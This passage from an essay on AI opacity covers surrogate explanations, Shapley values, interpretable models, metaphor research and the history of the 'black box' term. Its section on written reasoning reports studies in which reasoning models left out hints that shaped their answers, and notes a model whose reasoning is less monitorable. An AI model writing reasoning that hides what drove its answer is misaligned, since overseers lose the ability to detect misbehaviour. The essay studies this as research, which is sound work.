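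Durán and Jongsma also discuss the worry that opaque systems will take choices away from patients, for instance by ranking treatments by how long they prolong life when a patient cares more about avoiding pain. They answer that this problem comes from offering only one option, and that a system could list several suitable treatments with their risks. That seems right, since a readable formula could also impose the same priority on everyone.

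Explanation matters more when someone has to accept a decision or appeal against it. If a bank refuses an applicant and tells her that its model is right about 98 per cent of borrowers, she still cannot tell whether it is right about her. She needs to know which details counted against her to challenge the refusal, for example by correcting a wrong date of birth or objecting to the use of her address. The Institute for Futures Studies' interview *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw* contrasts such decisions with weather forecasts, which may be valuable simply because they are accurate.

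The same interview gives another reason to value explanations, based on the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Someone who understands that scissors work by leverage can make a better pair with longer handles, and Mokyr attributes the rapid growth of science since the Enlightenment to this kind of knowledge. AlphaFold 2 can give a biologist an accurate shape for a protein, but she may not learn from the shape alone why the protein folds that way.

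Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL are concerned about people's ability to direct AI at all. *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers their editorial in *Science*. They argue that AI systems are learning more about people while people understand less about the systems. AI increasingly helps design other AI, and large groups of AI systems may exchange messages in ways that depart from human language and reasoning. Horvitz and West worry that outputs will come to match what people expect rather than what is true, and that people will gradually stop questioning them. They argue that people must monitor what the systems do, notice how the systems are changing people's goals and judgements, and remain willing and able to question, audit and steer the systems.

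People could lose the habit of checking a model because its outputs had been right for years, so a record of accurate outputs does not answer this concern. But some ways of questioning a model do not require an explanation of it. The astronomers question each method of making an image when they compare several, and an auditor questions a lending model by resubmitting a loan application with a different address.

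The premise that justified reliance always requires an explanation is therefore too strong. A biologist can rely on AlphaFold 2 without an explanation, and a farmer can rely on a weather forecast without one. The premise is much more plausible for the refused applicant. She needs to know what counted against her and what would have changed the result, though she doesn't need a complete account of the network.

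### Local surrogate models

Several after-the-fact methods are meant to provide this kind of answer. One of the most widely used is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original one for inputs close to a particular case. To explain a refusal, LIME creates many altered versions of the application, runs them through the bank's model and records the outputs. It then looks for a weighted sum g of a few inputs that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

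Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g

Here z is an altered application, f(z) is the output of the bank's model, and π(z) is larger the more similar z is to the original application. The weights in g are the explanation. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for models of any design.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated one use of LIME with a deliberately bad model. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered most to the model's answer, which were patches of snow, only three still did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

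This is a success for after-the-fact explanation, although there was only one fault and people could easily recognise it. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) notes that LIME's inventors acknowledged its limits, writing that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model.

The counting network for "exclusive or" shows how a surrogate can mislead. Its output rises in step with x1 + x2 until that sum reaches 1, then falls at the same rate. The best weighted sum gives both inputs a weight of 1 near (0.2, 0.2) and −1 near (0.8, 0.8), and each of these surrogates is accurate in its own neighbourhood. At (0.5, 0.5), however, the output is at its peak of 1 and falls if either input moves up or down. If the altered inputs are spread evenly around that point, the rises and falls cancel, so the best weighted sum gives both inputs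 a weight of 0. A reader would wrongly conclude that neither input affects the output there.

Durán and Jongsma object more generally to explaining one algorithm with another. They argue that users have no reason to believe a heatmap or decision tree represents the original model, however convincing it looks, because the algorithm that produced it is also opaque. This goes too far as a criticism of LIME, whose surrogate may be a five-term formula that anyone can read. Users may still doubt that the formula matches the model. They can test this by comparing the outputs of the two on new cases, though two models with the same outputs may still work differently inside.

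### Shapley values

Another popular approach divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Lundberg and Lee adapted the rule to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The method compares the case in question with a baseline, such as a typical applicant. It switches the inputs one by one from their baseline values to the applicant's values and records how much the output changes each time. Since the result can depend on the order, each input's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. For two inputs and a baseline of (0, 0), the value of x1 at the point (1, 1) is

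φ1 = ½ [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)]

Suppose x1 is 1 if an applicant has a short employment record, x2 is 1 if she has a large existing loan, and an output of 1 means refusal. One bank refuses only applicants with both problems, so its model computes "x1 and x2". Another refuses applicants with either problem, so its model computes "x1 or x2". An applicant with both problems applies to both banks, and each refuses her. The baseline is an applicant with neither problem.

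| | "x1 and x2" | "x1 or x2" |
|---|---|---|
| f(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| f(1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| f(0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| f(1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both banks can truthfully tell her that her employment record and her loan each contributed half of the refusal. But the first bank would accept her if she paid off the loan, while the second would also require a longer employment record. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but they do not show what she would have to change to be accepted.

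The two banks could be told apart by their interaction, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0), which is 1 for "and" and −1 for "or". But a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs, and larger groups may interact too, so a complete list would soon be as hard to read as the model. With so many combinations of inputs, exact Shapley values can also take too long to calculate, so SHAP usually relies on estimates or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

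The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the first bank compares the applicant with someone who has a short record but no loan, the refusal is attributed entirely to her loan. The second bank would refuse both people, so under the same comparison there is no difference in outcome to attribute. No fact about the model determines which comparison is right.

### Tests of the explanations

Researchers have also tested whether explanations depend on the model they are supposed to explain. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that mattered most to an image model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change completely. The maps from some methods did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same,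 even though the network could no longer recognise anything. These maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would. Viewers had found them convincing because a person looking for a bird would also look at its outline. Heap and colleagues later used the same kind of control on the features of language models.

In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for types of model as flexible as neural networks, any explanation method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. These methods, which include SHAP, give each input a value. "Complete" means that the values for all inputs add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. "Linear" means that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its values are the sums of theirs.

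For example, suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives a score of 40 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 60 to an applicant who earns £50,000. Completeness requires the method to give her income a value of +20, whatever the model does at other incomes. The value would be the same whether her score would rise if she earned £51,000 or fall because the model has learned some oddity in the records.

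The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on the models banks use, most of which are probably smoother than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that once people have decided exactly what they want to know, they can often find out by running the model repeatedly. The bank can learn what her score would be at £51,000 by entering that figure. The two banks that refused the applicant with a large loan could try her application without the loan, and they would get different answers.

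The premise that after-the-fact explanations are not good enough is therefore true if people want a faithful account of how the model works, but false for many narrower questions, including some that matter most to the refused applicant. The bank's answer to such a question would be reliable even if nobody knew how the model had computed its decision. But she might not be able to act on the answer, which could be that the model would approve her if she were ten years younger.

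### Written reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take this text as an explanation of how they reached the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

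When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. For both models, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Someone who read only the reasoning would often have found a detailed argument for an answer that the model would not have given without the hint.

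Both models are old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The problem persists, however. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading that reasoning.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results, the text has to contain part of the calculation, and a false step in it may lead to a false answer. The multiple-choice questions did not require the models to write anything about the hint. A hospital could therefore check the text for errors, but it should not treat the absence of a suspicious remark as proof that nothing improper influenced the answer.

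### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can understand, rather than rely on after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones. An explanation that agrees with the original model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user cannot tell whether a given case is one of them. An explanation that agreed in every case would make the original model unnecessary.

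Her best-known example is a substitute for COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending. An algorithm produced the following list from records of defendants in Florida. The list predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years.

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
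- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that these three rules and a default are about as accurate as COMPAS. Both the list and COMPAS are wrong about roughly one person in three. But a defendant can check the list in a few seconds and see what to object to. For example, the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone who reads the list can see this difference, though that does not make it fair.

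Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or income, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. The Rashomon effect gives a reason to expect this, since many models fit the same records and some of them are likely to be simple. Later work on the pneumonia project also supports her. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each property of the patient and a few terms for pairs of properties. It predicted deaths about as well as the opaque methods they compared it with, and doctors could find the term for asthma and correct it.

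The claim is harder to defend for images and text. A single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use, and nobody has written a short list of rules for reading X-rays that works well. OpenAI tried to build readable networks for text by training weight-sparse language models, but in 2025 its researchers still found it difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the leading models have. Durán and Jongsma object that demanding interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of using AI in medicine.

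If a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, choosing it can harm patients. Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer, and the opaque model detects 95 of them while the readable one detects 90. Choosing the readable model would mean missing five more cancers. But detection helps patients only if doctors act on the warnings. If doctors followed up 80 per cent of the opaque model's warnings and 90 per cent of the readable model's, because they could see the reasons for them, 76 patients would get treatment with the opaque model and 81 with the readable one. These figures are invented, and the argument for the readable model depends on how people behave when they can see how a model works.

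In a 2021 paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments on how seeing a model's formula affects people's use of its predictions. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. Some could see its formula and others only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight, but its predictions were the same for everyone. People who saw the two-input formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but the researchers did not find that they followed its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, for instance with an unusual flat that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

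The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and doctors might do better. Still, the result is more consistent with the pneumonia case than it seems, because the researchers there found the asthma rule while studying a model before anyone used it, and had time to ask why the rule was there. The participants had to find each mistake while using the model to estimate prices. A readable model may therefore be more useful to the people who approve it than to those who use it every day.

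People who use a model every day often need a second source of evidence more than an explanation. Wood and Rebera think that people with good judgement and some knowledge of an opaque system can use it responsibly. They describe a security system that wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. The guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. She doesn't know why the system made the mistake, but she has the video, time to watch it and the authority to ignore the warning. If the same system controlled a weapon that fired by itself, people might not be able to stop it in time.

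## Whether metaphors change what people think about AI

A legislator who orders a bank to open its "black box" might have given the same order if she had heard only that nobody could explain the model. The metaphor influenced her only if she would have decided differently without it, and she may not know whether she would have.

People who say that metaphors matter may be making any of three claims. The first is that metaphors reveal attitudes, as when someone who resents AI companies calls AI a thief. A survey can support this. The second is that metaphors influence attitudes, which researchers can test by randomly assigning people different metaphors for the same thing and comparing their opinions. The third and most ambitious is that metaphors influence policy, which requires evidence that officials would have decided differently without them.

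### Metaphor as a way of thinking

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphors shape thought as well as speech. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* illustrates their theory with the metaphor of cancer as an enemy in a war, which in their view guides people's opinions and behaviour. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of the "refugee flood", a phrase that makes border fences seem a natural response to refugees because dams hold back floods.

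*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) points out that claims that metaphors shape thought rested largely on the analysis of language. Language is weak evidence about thought because people can use a metaphor without reasoning from it, as when they call a computer device a mouse without expecting it to behave like an animal.

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by matching relations in the source with relations in the target. If crime is a beast, the city is its prey and the police are the hunters. Hunters catch beasts and cage them, which suggests that the police should catch criminals and jail them. The beast's fur has no counterpart because it plays no part in these relations. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) draw on later work by Bowdle and Gentner to suggest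 that people store the most striking similarities. After hearing the metaphor many times, people may form a lasting picture of crime that resembles their picture of wild animals.

Different metaphors should then lead to different conclusions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite earlier research in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether the metaphor was flowing water or a teeming crowd. In the crowd metaphor, a resistor (a component that limits the current) corresponds to a gate. Two gates side by side let more people through than one, just as two resistors side by side let more current through. Someone who thinks of resistors as obstructions in a stream may wrongly conclude that two side by side let less current through than one.

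### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of the theory is about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and kill or cage it.

The researchers then gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read a version that called crime a beast preying on the city, and the other half read one that called it a virus infecting the city. The figures were the same in both versions, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. They counted more police or harsher sentences as enforcement, and better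 schools or less poverty as social reform.

Four online experiments followed, each with usable answers from roughly 170 to 250 people. In the last two, participants chose one of four issues to investigate, and the researchers counted choosing police or prisons as enforcement.

| Experiment | Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the report, with matching verbs | 74% | 56% |
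| 2 | One word at the start of the report | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | In a separate task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | One word at the start of the report | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | One word at the end of the report | 31% | 36% |

In the third experiment, people had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before they read a report that contained neither word. This had no effect. Neither did putting the metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by influencing how people interpret what they read next. For example, the phrase "defense systems have weakened", which describes the city in the report, may suggest an immune system to one reader and a city wall to another.

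Hardly any of the students noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had affected them most, only 3 per cent chose the metaphor, while most chose the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions. The legislator might likewise sincerely cite the number of loan refusals as the reason for her order.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky stress that the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points in the second and fourth experiments, while Republicans differed from other participants by only 8 or 9. The higher figure for the second experiment comes from reclassifying people who had asked only for more police, based on what they thought police were for. But the groups were small, so the true difference in the fourth experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 31 points.

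### Attempts to repeat the result

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that the metaphors still had an effect when people chose from a list of solutions. Steen and colleagues followed this up with four experiments. They added a version that called crime simply "a problem", and in half of the texts they replaced other figurative phrases, such as the one about weakened defence systems. Participants ranked five measures against crime. Each participant's score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two.

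In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. These differences were no larger than chance would produce, and the other figurative phrases made no difference either. The three smaller experiments, one of them in Dutch, also found no effect of the metaphor.

In two of these experiments, people also gave their preferences before reading the report. Support for enforcement rose after reading in every group, from an average of 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime made people favour enforcement. However, the earlier question was about the country's top ten cities and the later one was about a single city with a sudden crime problem, so people may have had good reason to answer differently.

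Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the disagreement to one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had earlier rated these programmes 59 on average, but by 2014 the average had fallen to 37. Steen and colleagues had followed the original study in counting the programmes as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky now counted them as reform, and looked only at each person's first choice.

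They combined part of the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new experiment, for a total of 876 people. Under the new classification, 34.0 per cent of those who had read about a beast ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 29.6 per cent of those who had read about a virus. Under the old classification, the virus group ranked enforcement first more often than the beast group.

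An effect is fragile if it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer. The new classification has independent support, because the ratings came from 242 people outside the experiments. The result would still be more convincing if Thibodeau and Boroditsky had announced the classification in advance, but they applied it to these data after Steen and colleagues had reported no effect.

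They therefore ran another experiment without the disputed measure, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor. The researchers report a statistically significant result because more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. However, the difference between the two groups is 7.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so this experiment cannot rule out chance by itself.

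If the true effect is around 5 points, none of these experiments was large enough to detect it reliably. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require nearly 1,600 people in each group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky now put the effect at 5 to 7 points, smaller than the gap of 10 to 20 points between Republicans and everyone else. In 2011 they had found the metaphor's effect to be the larger of the two. They argue that people repeat and extend metaphors in real debates, which might lead to larger shifts, but they did not test this.

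They also object that "problem" is not a neutral word. When people rated how severe each description made crime seem on a scale of 0 to 100, the averages were 58 for "problem", 78 for "virus" and 80 for "beast". This is a good reason not to treat responses to "problem" as the opinions people would have had without any metaphor, but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between the beast and the virus.

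The crime studies therefore give modest support to the claim that metaphors change attitudes. Steen and colleagues suggest that people may understand crime well enough not to need a metaphor for it. Most people know much less about neural networks, so metaphors could have more influence there.

### One assistant, several descriptions

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested metaphors on people who then used the system described. Participants planned a holiday with what they believed was a chatbot, but five trained customer-support workers typed the replies, using a database of flights and hotels. The workers did not know what each participant had read about the bot.

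The researchers told each of four groups that the bot was modelled after a different kind of person: a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive. Earlier raters had associated the first two with low competence and the last two with high competence. A fifth group received no metaphor. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected that they were talking to a human. The remaining 140 participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

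| Average rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to use the bot again | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People who expected little of the assistant liked it better after using it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. The rival assimilation theory predicts that people who expect a competent assistant will see one. It fit the results for warmth better, since people were more willing to cooperate with a bot described with a warm metaphor, such as "toddler" or "professional".

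In a separate study, people who had not yet used the bot were more eager to try it when the metaphor suggested competence and warmth. A company may therefore attract customers with a flattering metaphor and then lose them because of it.

This experiment is good evidence that metaphors can affect attitudes to AI. The researchers assigned the metaphors at random, and the service was the same apart from chance differences between conversations. But the assistant was as capable as a person, so anyone who expected the ability of a toddler was bound to be pleasantly surprised. A bad chatbot might have confirmed those low expectations. The metaphors also concerned ability and friendliness, while "black box" implies nothing definite about how well a system works.

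### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

Even ordinary names for a system can affect how people judge it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. In the first, each participant saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", with no other description of the system. Participants rated properties such as its complexity, its familiarity and how far people could control it, and judged whether it or a human would be better at tasks such as medical diagnosis.

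The second experiment reused scenarios from a study by Lee in which either an algorithm or a human manager made decisions about employees. Lee had found that people trusted the algorithm less than the manager for hiring and evaluating work, but about equally for assigning and scheduling work. Langer and colleagues replaced the word "algorithm" with other terms.

In the two experiments, the choice of term affected how complex a system seemed and how much people trusted it, among other judgements. Langer and colleagues warn that studies may therefore disagree only because they use different words. A survey that finds distrust of "algorithms" at banks might have found less, or more, if it had used the term "computer programs". The researchers add that companies or officials could choose terms strategically.

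The experiments show that wording can affect people's attitudes, but they are less informative about metaphor because most of the ten terms are literal. Some of the terms also describe different things. A robot, unlike a statistical model, usually has a body, so people who rate the two differently may be picturing different machines rather than responding to the words' connotations.

### The metaphors people choose

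Another approach is to ask people for their own metaphors. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They ran the survey in 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, with participants who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After filtering out answers that resembled ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 valid metaphors. They used a computer to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors.

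The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain (about 10 per cent each), followed by a search engine (9 per cent), and an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each). Others included a genie (4 per cent), a child (4 per cent), a friend (2 per cent) and a god (1 per cent). Only 57 people, or 0.5 per cent, described AI as a thief.

To measure how human-like AI was in each answer, the researchers covered the word for AI and had a language model estimate the probability of different pronouns in its place:

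A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

In "AI is a teacher", for example, "he" or "she" is more likely than "it", so A is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. The score measures wording, but someone who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it supplies answers. To measure warmth and competence, the researchers compared each metaphor's meaning with lists of words that people associate with these qualities.

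Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. People compared AI more often with teachers, friends and assistants, and less often with computers and search engines. The survey could not establish why, but chatbots had also improved and spread, so people may have changed their metaphors because they had used different products.

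Women and non-binary people trusted AI less than men did, and chose metaphors that were more human-like but less warm and competent. Non-white participants trusted AI more than white participants did, and their metaphors were more human-like, warmer and more competent. Older people trusted AI more than younger people did, and more often called it a friend.

The genie metaphor was unusually common among women and non-binary people, who trusted AI less than men did, and among non-white participants, who trusted it more than white participants did. So the same metaphor seems able to accompany quite different attitudes, perhaps because a genie grants wishes but in many stories the person who makes the wish regrets it.

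Metaphors helped to predict trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date of the survey and the use of AI tools together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6. The pattern was similar for willingness to adopt AI. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less.

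These results support the claim that metaphors reveal attitudes, although almost four-fifths of the variation in trust remained unexplained. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot show that the metaphors caused the trust. Someone may distrust AI because a company used her drawings without permission, and call it a thief for the same reason. Participants also had to think of a metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, which may have affected their answers.

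### From opinions to policy

None of these studies tested whether metaphors affect policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention cases in which a metaphor accompanied a matching policy. Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, longer sentences followed, and the US imprisonment rate has since more than quadrupled. In Chicago, an epidemiologist ran a crime-prevention programme that treated crime like a contagious disease. But a president who already wants longer sentences has a good reason to speak of war, and an epidemiologist would probably think of contagion anyway. Reviews of the metaphors in AI policy, such as Matthijs Maas's, face the same difficulty.

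Participants in the crime experiments, who were students and members of the public, spent only a few minutes on a fictional city. A legislator may debate a bill for months, hear several competing metaphors and take advice from lawyers and lobbyists, all of which could weaken the effect of any one word. But if the public is evenly divided over a law, a shift of 5 points could decide whether it passes.

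None of these studies compared "black box" with another description. It was not among Langer and colleagues' ten terms or the 20 main metaphors in Cheng and colleagues' survey. Researchers could test the metaphor's effect by giving everyone the same account of a bank's model and its refusals. One group would read that the model is a black box, and the other that its calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Both groups would then choose between a law requiring the bank to publish the model's weights and one requiring it to test its decisions for unfair treatment. If the metaphor makes people think of hidden contents, a larger share of the first group than of the second should choose publication. The experiment would need more than 3,000 participants to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points.

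## The black box metaphor: its origin, its implications and its critics

Engineers used the term "black box" long before critics applied it to machine-learning models. In the 1940s, British airmen used it for the sealed navigation units in their aircraft, which a crew could operate without knowing what was inside. It later became the name of a scientific method, and only after that did people use it to criticise a system.

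### A method for studying anything

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, to the black box. According to *The Black Box*, an online summary of the chapter, the problem arose in electrical engineering. When a sealed bomb-sight stopped working properly, engineers had to decide whether to scrap it, but they weren't allowed to open it. They could apply any voltage to its input terminals, record the output, and infer what they could about the contents.

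Ashby describes elsewhere in the book how an engineer might study an unknown system. She feeds it a regular electrical wave of one frequency, notes certain features of the output, and repeats the test at other frequencies until she can work out some of the system's properties. Biologists often interfere less, and might put a piece of meat near an ants' nest and watch what the ants do.

His black boxes included everyday objects as well as sealed equipment. A child learning to open a door, for example, turns the handle and watches the latch without seeing the mechanism that connects them. The chapter extends the idea to bicycles, dogs and brains, and its summary concludes that objects have no insides. This is hard to accept for a bomb-sight, whose makers could list its parts. A more modest conclusion is that what people can learn about an object depends on which inputs they can try and which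 outputs they can record. "Black box" here describes the observer's situation and does not criticise the object.

Psychologists also described people as black boxes. Kevin Hamilton, an artist and researcher at the University of Illinois, writes in The Hedgehog Review that the black box emerged after the Second World War as a metaphor for both the computer and the human mind. Workplace designers, who had treated work as a set of learned movements, began to think of a machine's operator as someone who received signals, processed them by trained routines and returned decisions.

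### Wiener's white boxes

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, contrasted black boxes with white ones in the 1961 preface to the second edition of his *Cybernetics* (1948). He remarked that the use of both terms was not well settled. He used "black box" for a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, although we may know nothing about the structure that performs it, and "white box" for one built to a definite plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output.

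Wiener wanted to imitate a black box with a combination of white ones. His method was to feed the same random electrical noise into all the boxes, multiply the black box's output by the output of each white box, and average each product over time. If the white boxes are suitably chosen, each average is that white box's weight in a sum that imitates the black box.

A much simpler version of the method works for "exclusive or". Suppose the four input pairs are equally likely and there are four white boxes. Box A always outputs 1. Box B outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and −1 when x1 is 1. Box C does the same for x2, and box D multiplies the outputs of B and C.

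| x1 | x2 | Black box | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average product with the black box | | | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The combination 0.5·A − 0.5·D gives the right answer in all four cases. It computes the answer by multiplying, so it does not show whether the black box contains the counting network, the subtracting network or something else. Wiener noted that the internal structure of the imitation "may be vastly different" from that of the black box. LIME and other surrogates have the same limitation.

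Today "white box" usually means that someone can see a system's workings, as when auditors with white-box access receive a model's weights. A trained network with published weights fits neither of Wiener's categories well. Anyone can learn its structure, so it is not a typical black box, but it is not a white box in his sense because nobody planned how its weights would produce its answers.

### Boxes that nobody questions and boxes that reveal

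The French sociologist Bruno Latour applied the term "black box" to facts as well as machines. In *Science in Action* (1987), a black box is something so well established that people use it without asking what is behind it. For example, biologists rely on the double-helix structure of DNA without rechecking the evidence for it. Latour later pointed out that when a machine runs well, the work behind it becomes invisible. People in a lecture hall may not think about the projector's many parts until it breaks down.

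Sande (2026), in *Black (holes) boxes all the way down*, gives similar examples from daily life. People take the train to work without understanding the logistics of the rail network, and cook with a blender without knowing how it is built. An engineer could explain the blender, but the cook has no reason to ask. By this standard, a bank's scoring formula with only three terms could still be a black box if the staff accept every score without question. A large network that researchers constantly probe would not be one, even though it is less well understood.

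Many people know the term best from reports of plane crashes. An aircraft's black box is usually bright orange, and investigators search for it because it stores instrument readings and cockpit sounds that reveal what happened. GenAI Works' *AI Ethics 101* points out that a self-driving car's recorder might show which road signs and obstacles the software had registered before an accident, but not why it reacted as it did. An investigator with such a recording, like Ashby's engineer, knows some of what went into the software and what came out, but unlike the engineer, she cannot choose the inputs.

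### How a method became a complaint

People worried about incomprehensible software well before modern machine learning, and an essay in Eurozine traces the worry to the 1960s. In 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem observed that engineers could still understand their black boxes, but he expected much larger ones whose structure nobody would understand. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that this had already happened, because large systems were built by teams over many years. By the time a system came into use, most of its programmers had left and no small group could understand it.

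In 1987 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a conversation between Weizenbaum and another computer scientist, Klaus Haefner. The magazine's editor, Michael Haller, said that complex programs were often impenetrable even to the people who wrote them, so people fell back on the "black box" model and asked only what results the machine gave for certain data. Haefner replied that a computer with unpredictable inner workings was dangerous. Haller described the same procedure as Ashby, but presented it as a last resort.

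Recommendation software brought the complaint to a wider public. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported that Chris Volinsky, whose team was competing for a Netflix prize, had admitted that his team's program for recommending films had become a black box. According to the Eurozine essay, he later said that the final version combined more than 800 models.

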